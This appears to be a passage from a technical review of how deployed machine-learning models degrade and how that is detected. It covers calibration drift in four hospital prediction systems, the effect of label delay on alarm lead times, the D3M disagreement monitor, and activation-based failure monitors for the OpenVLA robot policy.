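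In many pairs the error grew slowly, but in some it stayed low for a long time and then rose steeply, a pattern the researchers call explosive. On one weather dataset, neural networks were accurate for about a year before their errors rose sharply, while ridge regression stayed accurate throughout. In other pairs the median error stayed fairly low while the gap between the best and worst quarter of the models widened, so the median did not reflect the growing number of bad predictions.

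For some clinics and airports, model errors rose and fell in a 365-day cycle, although the data had no visible seasonal pattern. An operator who treated every rise as a failure would replace some models shortly before their errors fell again.

Vela and colleagues observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs. This doesn't mean that 91% of deployed models fail, because all the deployments were simulated, nobody retrained the models as they aged, and nearly half the datasets covered airports. The 91% also includes both slow and explosive growth in error, and the paper gives no minimum increase that counts as degradation.

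Each point on an explosive curve comes from a different model with its own training date, so the curve shows what tends to happen to models of a given age, not the history of a single model. Random training dates also spread the effect of any one event, such as a storm or a market crash, over many model ages.

The researchers conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models and not in the data, because two types of model can age very differently on the same dataset. But a frozen model doesn't change, so its average error would stay the same if the inputs and their relation to the target did. The researchers excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, but the relation between the inputs and the target could still have changed in the datasets they kept. A better explanation is that the models differ in how sensitive they are to changes that a plot of the target doesn't show.

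A shortcut that stopped working could produce such a curve, but Vela and colleagues did not measure reliance on any shortcut. They show that the importance of some inputs changed over time, even from positive to negative. But those values come from new models trained at different dates, so they do not show an ageing model changing what it relies on. Vela and colleagues did not test an alarm either. They recommend measuring errors as often as possible, which is much harder for a diagnosis than for a forecast of tomorrow's temperature.

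### Four clinical systems over 18 to 24 months

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems that one large healthcare organisation used for real patients. Nobody changed the models or their decision thresholds during the study. The table gives each system's AUROC and calibration slope before deployment, in the first six months of use, and after that.

| System | What it predicts | Time until labels arrive | AUROC | Calibration slope |
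|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 1–3 days | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from CT and MR scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 |

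AUROC measures how well the scores rank patients, also called discrimination. The calibration slope measures whether the risks themselves are right. It is the number b in

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds predicted by the model.

A perfectly calibrated model has a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. System A ended with a slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the slope and intercept together, by the end a predicted risk of 80% corresponded to an actual risk of about 65%, and a predicted risk of 5% corresponded to one of about 8%.

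Kopanitsa concludes that calibration drift often came before a loss of discrimination. This fits systems A and B, where AUROC hardly changed in the first six months while the calibration slope fell by 0.13. It doesn't fit system D, whose AUROC fell by 0.03 in the same period. In system C, discrimination fell too little to tell whether calibration drift came first.

The averages over all four systems are also weaker evidence than they seem that calibration declined before AUROC. Over the first three months, the calibration slope was 0.08 lower than before deployment and AUROC was 0.01 lower, but only the change in slope was clearly distinguishable from zero. Over the first six months, both changes were clearly distinguishable from zero. Calibration may have started to decline earlier, or both may have started to decline at the same time, with the change in calibration large enough to detect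 sooner.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven acute kidney injury models whose calibration worsened over nine years while their discrimination stayed stable. A calibration alarm on those models would have been false if the harm event is a loss of discrimination. But if staff use the predicted risks to decide whom to treat, the miscalibration is itself the harm, and an alarm based on it comes after the harm has begun.

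Some of the drift in Kopanitsa's study could come from a system working well. When staff act on a correct warning, they may prevent the event, and the patient then counts as a wrong prediction. This would make the model look overconfident from the day of deployment. Systems A and B, which sent warnings to ward staff, had the largest falls in calibration slope. Kopanitsa acknowledges this effect but did not model it. Prevention probably doesn't explain all of the drift. If it were widespread, system A's outcome rate should have fallen unless patients were also becoming sicker, but the rate stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%.

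### Missing and late inputs

Calibration can't be measured without labels, so Kopanitsa also tracked signals available as soon as a system makes a prediction, mainly the share of expected inputs that were missing and the delay before data reached the model. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and forms that staff had not yet completed.

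The calibration slope was lower when more inputs were missing in all four systems. The standardised coefficients, which allow comparison between signals measured in different units, ranged from −0.42 in system A to −0.21 in system D. Late data was clearly associated with the slope in every system except C. Coefficients for changes in pat
ients' demographics were close to zero in all four systems, so a hospital that monitored only its patients' age and sex would have seen little sign of the decline.

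These signals could also matter for shortcuts. If a recent blood pressure reading is missing, a frozen model has to predict from the remaining inputs, which could include a cue such as the ward or the time of day. Its reliance on that cue would grow as more readings went missing, just as reliance on tokens grows when a scanner makes lung shadows fainter. Kopanitsa did not measure reliance, so the study can't show whether this happened.

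The evidence that missing inputs give a warning is limited. Each system supplies only 18 to 24 monthly values, and quantities that change steadily over the same period will correlate even if neither causes the other. The pooled regression allows for a steady trend over time, but it does not rule out a common cause, such as a reorganisation that both delays laboratory results and changes which patients get treatment.

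Kopanitsa also related missing and late inputs to performance one and two intervals later, and reported that the order held when any one system was left out. But the paper gives no coefficients for these delayed effects, and elsewhere it says the signals either came before the decline in performance or changed along with performance. It sets no alarm threshold and reports no lead times.

Estimating a false-alarm rate would require periods or systems in which inputs went missing but performance held. All four systems declined to some degree, so the study has no stable system for comparison. The systems are anonymous and come from one organisation, which makes it hard to judge how far the results apply elsewhere.

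Kopanitsa mainly compares these signals with monitoring that waits for outcomes, so an "early" signal may come before anyone can measure a failure but not before the failure itself. Suppose a laboratory result is missing when system C scores a patient. The hospital can record the gap at once, while the correct diagnosis, which is needed to measure the error, may take eight weeks. The patient still receives the worse prediction on the day the result goes missing.

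Kopanitsa recommends using missing and late inputs to decide when to investigate, and labels to confirm what happened. This is sensible even without a proven lead time, because a hospital can often repair a broken laboratory connection without knowing how much harm it did.

### How label delay uses up a warning

When performance crosses a threshold, an alarm based on labels goes off only after the labels arrive, so each day of delay shortens its warning by a day. A monitor that would give eight days' warning with immediate labels gives none if the labels take nine days.

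The mental health simulation in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* uses a classifier that predicts whether technology workers have sought treatment for a mental health condition. Over 20 steps, the simulation gradually weakens the link between seeking treatment and reporting that poor mental health interferes with work. This causes the fall in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) mentioned earlier, from 78% to below 70%.

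The simulation assumes 300 cases a day and 500 cases per step, so each step takes about 1.7 days. The alarm goes off when precision is more than 5 percentage points below its starting value. With immediate labels, it first goes off at step 6, or day 10. The harm event here is the first of three consecutive steps with precision below 70%, a rule the paper uses to locate the classifier's breaking point. In this run, it occurs at step 11, or about day 18.

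| Label delay | Day of alarm | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 days |
| One week | 17 | 1 day |
| One month | 40 | −22 days |
| One year | 375 | −357 days |

The simulation ends after about 33 days, so an alarm delayed by a month would come after it ended. In that month, the classifier would handle another 9,000 cases and give a positive answer on about half of them. If precision stayed at 69%, roughly 450 more of those positive answers would be wrong than at the original precision.

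Even the eight-day lead overstates the useful warning. Each step contains about 280 positive predictions, so chance alone moves precision by around 2.5 percentage points. The alarm at step 6 disappears at the next step and returns for good only at step 10. An operator who waited for a lasting alarm would have less than two days' warning if labels arrived immediately, and none if they arrived a week late.

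Monitors that used only the inputs could not fill this gap. The simulation changes how people's answers relate to treatment but not the distribution of the answers. A frozen model's activations and predictions depend only on its inputs, so their distributions stay the same too. In such a case, no label-free monitor can do better than chance.

One test's alarms all came from sampling noise, though the first came early enough to look like a warning if judged by its date alone. The test compared each of the 22 inputs with earlier data and raised an alarm if any differed by more than a set amount. It did so at 14 of 21 readings, starting at step 2, four steps before the alarm based on labels. The inputs had not changed, but with 22 of them, noise easily pushes one over the limit.

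The delay in learning clinical outcomes also varies between patients. System D predicts bad outcomes within 30 days. A hospital may learn of a bad outcome after a week, but it can't record a patient as free of one until the 30 days have passed. The first labels are therefore mostly bad outcomes, and a calibration estimate based on them would make the model's predicted risks look too low. The hospital has to wait the full 30 days or correct for the patients whose outcomes aren't yet recorded.

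### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A model's own confidence is the simplest substitute for labels. If a classifier is calibrated, its expected accuracy equals its average confidence,

estimated accuracy = (1/n) Σ p(chosen answer for case i),

where n is the number of cases. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident on 600 of 1,000 cases and 70% confident on the other 400. Its estimated accuracy is 85%. If harder cases later become more common, so that only 300 have 95% confidence and 700 have 70%, the estimate falls to 77.5%. The hospital learns of the decline the same day.

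This works only while the classifier stays calibrated, and Kopanitsa's results suggest that calibration is one of the first things to change in service. By the later phase, system A's high scores overstated the risk, so an estimate based on them would also have been wrong. The hospital could recalibrate the scores, but it would need recent labels. A broken shortcut is a particularly bad case because a model can keep giving confident scores based on a cue that no longer predicts anything.

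In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues examined how well measures of uncertainty hold up when the data shift. One measure comes from a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks may agree on familiar inputs because they all learned the right answers from the training data. Nothing forces them to agree on unfamiliar inputs, so their disagreement can reveal uncertainty that a single network's output would not show.

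### Disagreement between sampled models

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces D3M, a monitor that uses disagreement without training many networks. It also doesn't need the training data once the model is in use, which helps when those data are patient records.

The first step is to train a network whose last layer is Bayesian, meaning that it produces a probability distribution over the categories' raw scores rather than a single score for each category. The monitor can draw many different sets of scores for the same patient from this distribution. The classifier averages each category's probability over such draws and predicts the category with the highest average.

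The second step measures how much disagreement is normal. The monitor takes a sample of m familiar cases and makes K sets of alternative answers. For each set k, it computes the share of cases where the alternative differs from the official answer,

D(k) = (number of cases where the two answers differ) / m,

and keeps the largest of the K values. It repeats this on many samples of familiar cases, which gives a reference distribution for the largest disagreement.

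In the third step, the monitor computes the same quantity on m recent cases. It raises an alarm if the result is among the highest values in the reference distribution, for example the top 10%. At that threshold, about 10% of samples will raise an alarm even when nothing has changed.

Suppose there are 50 cases (m) and 100 sets of alternative answers (K), and each alternative answer has a 10% chance of differing from the official one. A set differs on 5 cases on average, but the largest disagreement among the 100 sets is typically 11 cases, and it exceeds 12 in fewer than one sample in ten. If the chance of a difference rises to 20%, the largest disagreement is typically 17 cases, which sets off the alarm.

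The example also shows that D3M is close to a confidence monitor. It draws scores separately for each case, so the alternative answers in a set do not come from a single consistent model. The average disagreement is the average probability that the draws give to answers other than the official one. If the classifier is as confident on the new cases as on the old ones, D3M will usually raise no alarm, whether or not the answers are right.

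Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives lack variety because they differ only in the last layer. To add variety, they spread the probabilities more evenly over the categories and pick each alternative answer at random according to those probabilities. The amount of spreading has to suit the dataset, since too much can cause constant alarms.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper proves limits on false and missed alarms for an idealised version of D3M. This version takes every model in a given class that makes no more errors on the training distribution than the deployed model does, and picks the one that disagrees most with the deployed model on the recent cases. It raises an alarm if the disagreement is larger than on familiar cases.

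In principle, this procedure is well suited to detecting shortcuts. Suppose lung shadows always reveal pneumonia and the metal token matches the diagnosis 95% of the time. If the deployed classifier relies on the token, its error rate is 5%, and a classifier that uses the shadows qualifies as an alternative. The two disagree on 5% of familiar scans. If the token stops predicting pneumonia, they disagree on 50%, which triggers the alarm.

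Now suppose the deployed classifier relies on the shadows and makes no errors. A classifier that relies on the token no longer qualifies as an alternative because it makes too many errors on familiar scans, so it can't cause a false alarm when the token stops predicting pneumonia. Unlike an ordinary drift detector, the idealised monitor can therefore distinguish a model that relies on the shortcut from one that doesn't.

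The guarantee assumes that there are only two categories and that the correct label for a given input stays the same, so it doesn't apply to the mental health simulation. It also doesn't apply when shadows are sometimes misleading and the token adds real information in training, as in the earlier worked example. In that case, a change in the token's meaning changes the probability of each diagnosis for a given combination of shadow and token.

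In the proof, a shift is harmful if some qualifying model disagrees with the deployed one more than it did before the shift. This matches a real rise in errors only under further conditions, including a limit on how far the inputs have moved. If the class of possible models is very flexible, it will contain one that disagrees with the deployed model on almost any new data, so the idealised monitor will also respond to harmless changes.

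The idealised monitor also misses some harmful shifts, no matter how many cases it examines. If the deployed model was poorly trained, the qualifying models may already disagree with it so much on familiar data that the disagreement can't rise further. The chance of an alarm is then of the same order as the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues recommend training a more accurate model to make this less likely.

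The practical version of D3M can't search through all the qualifying models, so it samples last layers at random instead. There is no guarantee that any of these samples gives a classifier that uses the shadows. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network that relies on a shortcut often still contains the core feature, so a last layer that uses this feature may exist. D3M may miss it because it samples around the last layer that training produced.

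### Benchmarks and hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other monitors on three datasets where earlier work had found that models get worse: heart disease records from different hospitals, a newly collected set of small photographs, and tumour images from different hospitals. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each monitor raised a correct alarm after seeing 50 cases.

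| Monitor | Heart disease | Photographs | Tumour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| Deep ensemble | 64 | 68 | 82 |
| Classifier that tells old data from new | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| MMD with a trained similarity measure | 27 | 5 | 69 |

Detectron, an earlier method, trains new models to disagree with the deployed one. It did better than D3M on two of the datasets, but it needs the training data and further training during use. The last two monitors, which look only for a difference between old and new data, hardly ever raised an alarm on the photographs. The three that use disagreement or uncertainty did much better on the photographs.

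On the heart disease records, D3M's results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points over ten runs with different random seeds, so a hospital that trained it once could get a monitor much better or worse than the average. With 20 cases, it detected 25% of the shifts on average, fewer than with 10.

The hospital test used records from general internal medicine and a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. In the first part, the researchers trained the model on patients from before 2018 and applied it to patients from each later half-year. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the other monitors. This is useful evidence on false alarms because real hospital data always change in some ways over several years.

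The natural changes in these records caused no failure. To create one, the researchers trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with a growing share of other ages. Performance fell clearly when that share was large, and D3M and the other monitors all detected the shift. The researchers did not test a broken shortcut with either the natural changes or the mixtures.

In these tests, an alarm is correct if the model is already making more errors on the cases the monitor has just examined. The paper defines deterioration as a higher error rate in use than in training. It reports how often D3M detects deterioration, but not how much advance warning it gives.

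D3M could shorten the time between a failure and its discovery. At 300 cases a day, a sample of 50 takes four hours to collect, while an alarm based on labels might take a month. If performance declined gradually, D3M might also respond to the first small losses, before accuracy fell to a level the hospital defined as harmful. To test that, the researchers would have to run D3M on a continuous stream, set the harmful level in advance, and record whether the alarm came before accuracy reached it.

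## A robot policy monitored from its internal activations

A robot can go from working normally to failing within a single attempt at a task, so a warning is useful only if it comes while the robot can still recover. Labels are easier to get than in a hospital because a simulator records at the end of each attempt whether it succeeded.

A robot policy is a program that chooses a robot's next movement. OpenVLA is a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs an arm movement. Mahato and Ren recorded OpenVLA's internal activations and tested whether those activations distinguish the steps just before a failure from other steps.

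### OpenVLA with part of its view covered

The experiment used five simulated household tasks from the LIBERO-10 collection, with 20 attempts at each task for each type of image. The researchers kept OpenVLA's weights frozen and changed only the image it received. OpenVLA succeeded in 57 of 100 attempts with the ordinary image and in 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image. Both sets of attempts began from the same arrangements of objects, so the rectangle probably caused the difference.

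The researchers also tried shifting the image, which they call camera jitter, and rescaling its colours. No attempt failed after the colour change, although 43 of 100 had failed with the ordinary image. They do not explain the difference, which raises some doubt about how comparable the conditions were. Without any failures, they also could not test a failure monitor on the altered colours.

### A readout of the steps before failure

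The main monitor is a linear probe that uses logistic regression, like Monin's predictor. At each step, its score for the activations h of one layer is

r = σ(w · (h − m)/s + b),

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each activation in the data used for fitting.

The time of failure, τ, is when the simulator first logged that the robot had grasped the wrong object, dropped an object or stopped making progress. If it logged none of these, τ is the time limit. A step t counts as positive if 0 ≤ τ − t ≤ 15, so each failed attempt has up to 16 positive steps. Nobody checked the logged times by hand, and Mahato and Ren acknowledge that a time limit may come long after recovery became impossible. They fitted the probe with a window of 20 steps but tested it with 15.

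They compared the probe with two simpler monitors. One scores each step by where its activations fall along the line between the average activations of failed and successful attempts. The other, action disagreement, measures how much OpenVLA's proposed movements vary across several slightly shifted copies of the same image, and doesn't use activations.

The table shows results for failed attempts, with activations from layer 16 of 32. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, is roughly the average share of flagged steps that are truly positive as the threshold varies.

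| Monitor | AUROC, rectangle | AUPRC, rectangle | AUROC, jitter | AUPRC, jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.352 | 0.689 | 0.062 |
| Difference of averages | 0.654 | 0.057 | 0.635 | 0.051 |
| Action disagreement | 0.496 | – | – | – |

Action disagreement did no better than guessing, another case in which an uncertainty measure gave no warning under shift. The probe ranked steps very well with the rectangle but much less well when the researchers applied it to camera jitter without refitting. The difference of averages performed only slightly worse under jitter than with the rectangle, and it scored slightly higher than the probe (0.731 versus 0.725) when the jitter test included successful attempts. Most of the probe's advantage was therefore specific to the rectangle data.

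### Many alarms from a good ranking

As with Monin's predictor, most alarms can be false when positive steps are rare, even if the AUROC is high. If π is the share of steps that are positive, the precision of an alarm is

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR is the share of positive steps that the monitor flags and FPR is the share of other steps that it flags.

Suppose a failed attempt lasts 520 steps, of which 16 are positive, so π is about 3%. If the scores of positive and other steps follow normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.972 means that a threshold with an FPR of 5% has a TPR of about 85%. The monitor flags 14 positive steps and 25 others, for a precision of about 35%. At the jitter AUROC of 0.689, a threshold with the same FPR flags about 3 positive steps and 25 others, for a precision of about 10%.

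To turn scores into warnings, Mahato and Ren set a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from attempts with the ordinary image. A warning starts after two consecutive steps above the threshold and lasts three steps. The layer-16 probe averaged 3.32 warnings per ordinary attempt, the lowest rate of any monitor they tested this way.

This number is hard to interpret as a false-alarm rate. The researchers counted warnings on the same attempts that set the threshold, so 5% of steps had to exceed it whatever the probe had learned. Some of the warnings may also have been correct, since 43 of the ordinary attempts failed. The average also doesn't show how many successful attempts had at least one warning, which an operator would want to know.

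An appendix reports lead times for the linear probes with the rectangle in place. These come from exploratory runs in which the robot paused whenever a warning was active.

| Layer | AUROC | Warnings per attempt | Lead time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.811 | 6.51 | 164 |
| 10 | 0.557 | 3.28 | 335 |
| 16 | 0.815 | 10.02 | 182 |

The longest lead time comes from the layer-10 probe, which ranked steps only slightly better than chance. The researchers fitted the probes to recognise the last 20 steps before a failure, so a warning 182 steps ahead counts as a false alarm under the study's own labels. With ten warnings in an attempt, a long lead can easily arise by chance, and the study lacks the comparison with random alarms that De Negri and colleagues made.

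### Shortcuts available to the monitor

A probe is a classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. Mahato and Ren fitted and tested theirs on separate runs, but both runs used the same tasks, starting arrangements and random seed. A test attempt could therefore closely repeat one from the fitting data. If the robot had dropped a pot near step 300 in the first run, the probe could learn to recognise how that scene looks around step 300 rather than any sign of the coming drop.

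The rectangle may have made this easier. Its appearance depended only on the seed, the task, the attempt and the step number, so the same step of both runs had the same rectangle. The camera jitter result is evidence that the probe had learned more than what the rectangle looked like. It doesn't rule out the other shortcuts, because the jitter attempts reused the starting arrangements, and the probe may respond to any degraded image or to how far the task has progressed.

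Mahato and Ren describe the test that would settle this. Researchers would fit the probe on some starting arrangements and seeds, then test it on others and, separately, on new tasks and new image changes. They would check the failure times and set the threshold using separate ordinary attempts. Mahato and Ren also propose comparing the probe with a monitor that uses only the images. It would also be useful to compare it with a monitor that receives only the task and the step number, since a probe that couldn't beat that monitor would give no evidence that it detects failure.

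Elapsed time is a particularly easy shortcut in this simulator. *SAFE* (2025), which tests monitors on several vision-language-action models, notes that LIBERO stops an attempt when the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit. A monitor could therefore separate the two perfectly just by counting steps. To prevent this, the paper computes AUROC only up to the length of the shortest attempt at each task.

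### New attempts at familiar tasks

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, tested a monitor that predicts whether a whole attempt by OpenVLA will fail. The monitor uses features extracted from OpenVLA's activations and averaged over 40 steps. The researchers ran all ten LIBERO-10 tasks from 50 starting arrangements each, with ordinary images, and held out 95 of the 500 attempts to test the monitor.

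They measured lead time to a point of no return, which is a better harm event than a time limit. To estimate that point, they restored saved simulator states and let OpenVLA continue four times from each, with some randomness in its movements. The point of no return is the first tested state from which at most 10% of continuations succeed, which with four continuations means none, provided the same holds for every later tested state.

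| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with an alarm | Failures with an alarm before the point of no return | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 |

The medians cover only failures that had an alarm in time. About half of the attempts in this test failed. If only 100 of 1,000 attempts failed, the middle threshold would give about 55 timely warnings and 225 false alarms.

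The lead times are also approximate. If OpenVLA succeeds from a given state a quarter of the time, it has a 32% chance of failing four times in a row from that state. The researchers tested states only within 40 steps of an alarm or a sudden rise in the predicted risk, so the monitor partly determined where they looked for the point of no return.

Before that point, the monitor separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.71. This can't be compared directly with 0.972, because predicting the outcome of an attempt is a different problem from recognising its last steps before failure. Even the 0.71 may come largely from a shortcut, which is identifying the task the robot was attempting. OpenVLA's success rate ranged from 12% on one task to 80% on another, and the published rates imply that a monitor that only identified the task would reach an AUROC of about 0.70 over the 500 attempts.

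The features give some support to this explanation. Three of the four features most closely linked to failure were most active in attempts at a single task, the one with the 12% success rate. One of these three was automatically described as showing the empty arm swinging into the workspace, a normal part of the task. The fourth feature responded to failures in four tasks, often when the arm had stalled near an object, so the monitor may also have learned something general.

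### New tasks and new conditions

*SAFE* tests for this kind of shortcut by keeping some tasks out of the data used to fit its monitors. The monitors are small networks that take the policy's last-layer activations as input and accumulate evidence over the attempt. For OpenVLA, the better of the two monitors had an AUROC of 0.73 on both familiar and unseen tasks. On a real robot running another policy, it scored 0.87 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on unseen ones.

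*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, a method that learns only from successful attempts. It learns what camera images and robot positions look like in those attempts and raises an alarm when they become too unusual. The researchers tested it on policies trained for one task each, with changes such as a camera bumped out of place, a crumpled towel or a towel of a new colour.

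| | Mahato and Ren | *SAFE* | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Activations in a middle layer | Activations in the last layer | Unusual images and robot positions |
| Test on unseen tasks | No | Yes | No |
| How they timed alarms | Steps before a logged failure | Share of the attempt elapsed, and comparison with failure times set by a person | Steps since the start of the attempt |
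| False alarms | 3.32 warnings per ordinary attempt, not all false | Above the target rate in three of five settings | Nearly all successes in some real-robot tests |

Of these three studies, only *SAFE* compared alarms with the time of failure on independent attempts. In plots from one random split of the tasks, many alarms came before a person watching the video judged that the robot had failed or needed help. The paper gives no median lead time. For unclear failures, the annotators marked the failure only after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had missed a grasp several times, which makes the warnings look earlier.

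With one policy, the monitor had flagged 40% of the failures by the end of the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so these alarms must depend mainly on the opening image and instruction. They may still be useful forecasts, but they are more likely to identify a difficult task or scene than a failure in progress.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) retested one of the SAFE monitors on a newer policy. An AI model used video to label when each failure happened. The score was the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. A monitor that flagged attempts at random from their first step would score 20%. The SAFE monitor scored 75.5% on familiar LIBERO-10 tasks and 34.9% on unseen ones. The researchers' own monitor, trained only on the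 part of each failed attempt before the failure, scored 75.1% on the familiar tasks and 47.9% on the unseen ones.

Xu and colleagues measure FAIL-Detect's detection time from the start of an attempt and compare it with the average time a successful attempt takes. This doesn't show whether the alarm came before the failure, since an alarm at step 100 could come long before the robot drops an object or just after. In their examples, the alarm comes as the robot loses its grip or fails to fold the towel, so it detects a failure already under way.

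Both methods use a form of conformal prediction to set thresholds from successful attempts, so that only a chosen share of future successes, such as 5%, should raise an alarm. Changed conditions break this guarantee, as drift did for the graph classifiers. When Xu and colleagues applied a threshold from ordinary conditions to the altered real-robot tasks, sometimes most attempts triggered an alarm, including nearly all the successful ones. Setting a new threshold for each condition helped, but an operator would first have to collect successful attempts under that condition.

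Xu and colleagues also found that their learned scores sometimes depended on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, instead of on the images. This could be another shortcut in a monitor, since an open gripper may accompany failure in one task and success in another. To prepare the monitor for new conditions, *SAFE-CAST*, a later version of SAFE described in *VLA-Scope* (2026), adds contrasting images and instructions to the data used to fit the monitor and set its thresholds.

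### What the robot itself relied on

None of the three studies measured whether the policy relied on a shortcut. The black rectangle removed some of the information OpenVLA needed. OpenVLA may then have moved towards the place where an object usually stands, or its movements may have become erratic. Success rates do not show which happened, and neither does a linear probe, because the policy may not use the information the probe detects.

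A behavioural probe could separate them. Researchers could swap the positions of two objects, cover them to different degrees and record whether the arm goes to the object named in the instruction or to that object's old position. Repeating the test from simulator states saved during an attempt would show whether reliance on position grows before the robot fails, and whether any change in the activations comes before that growth.
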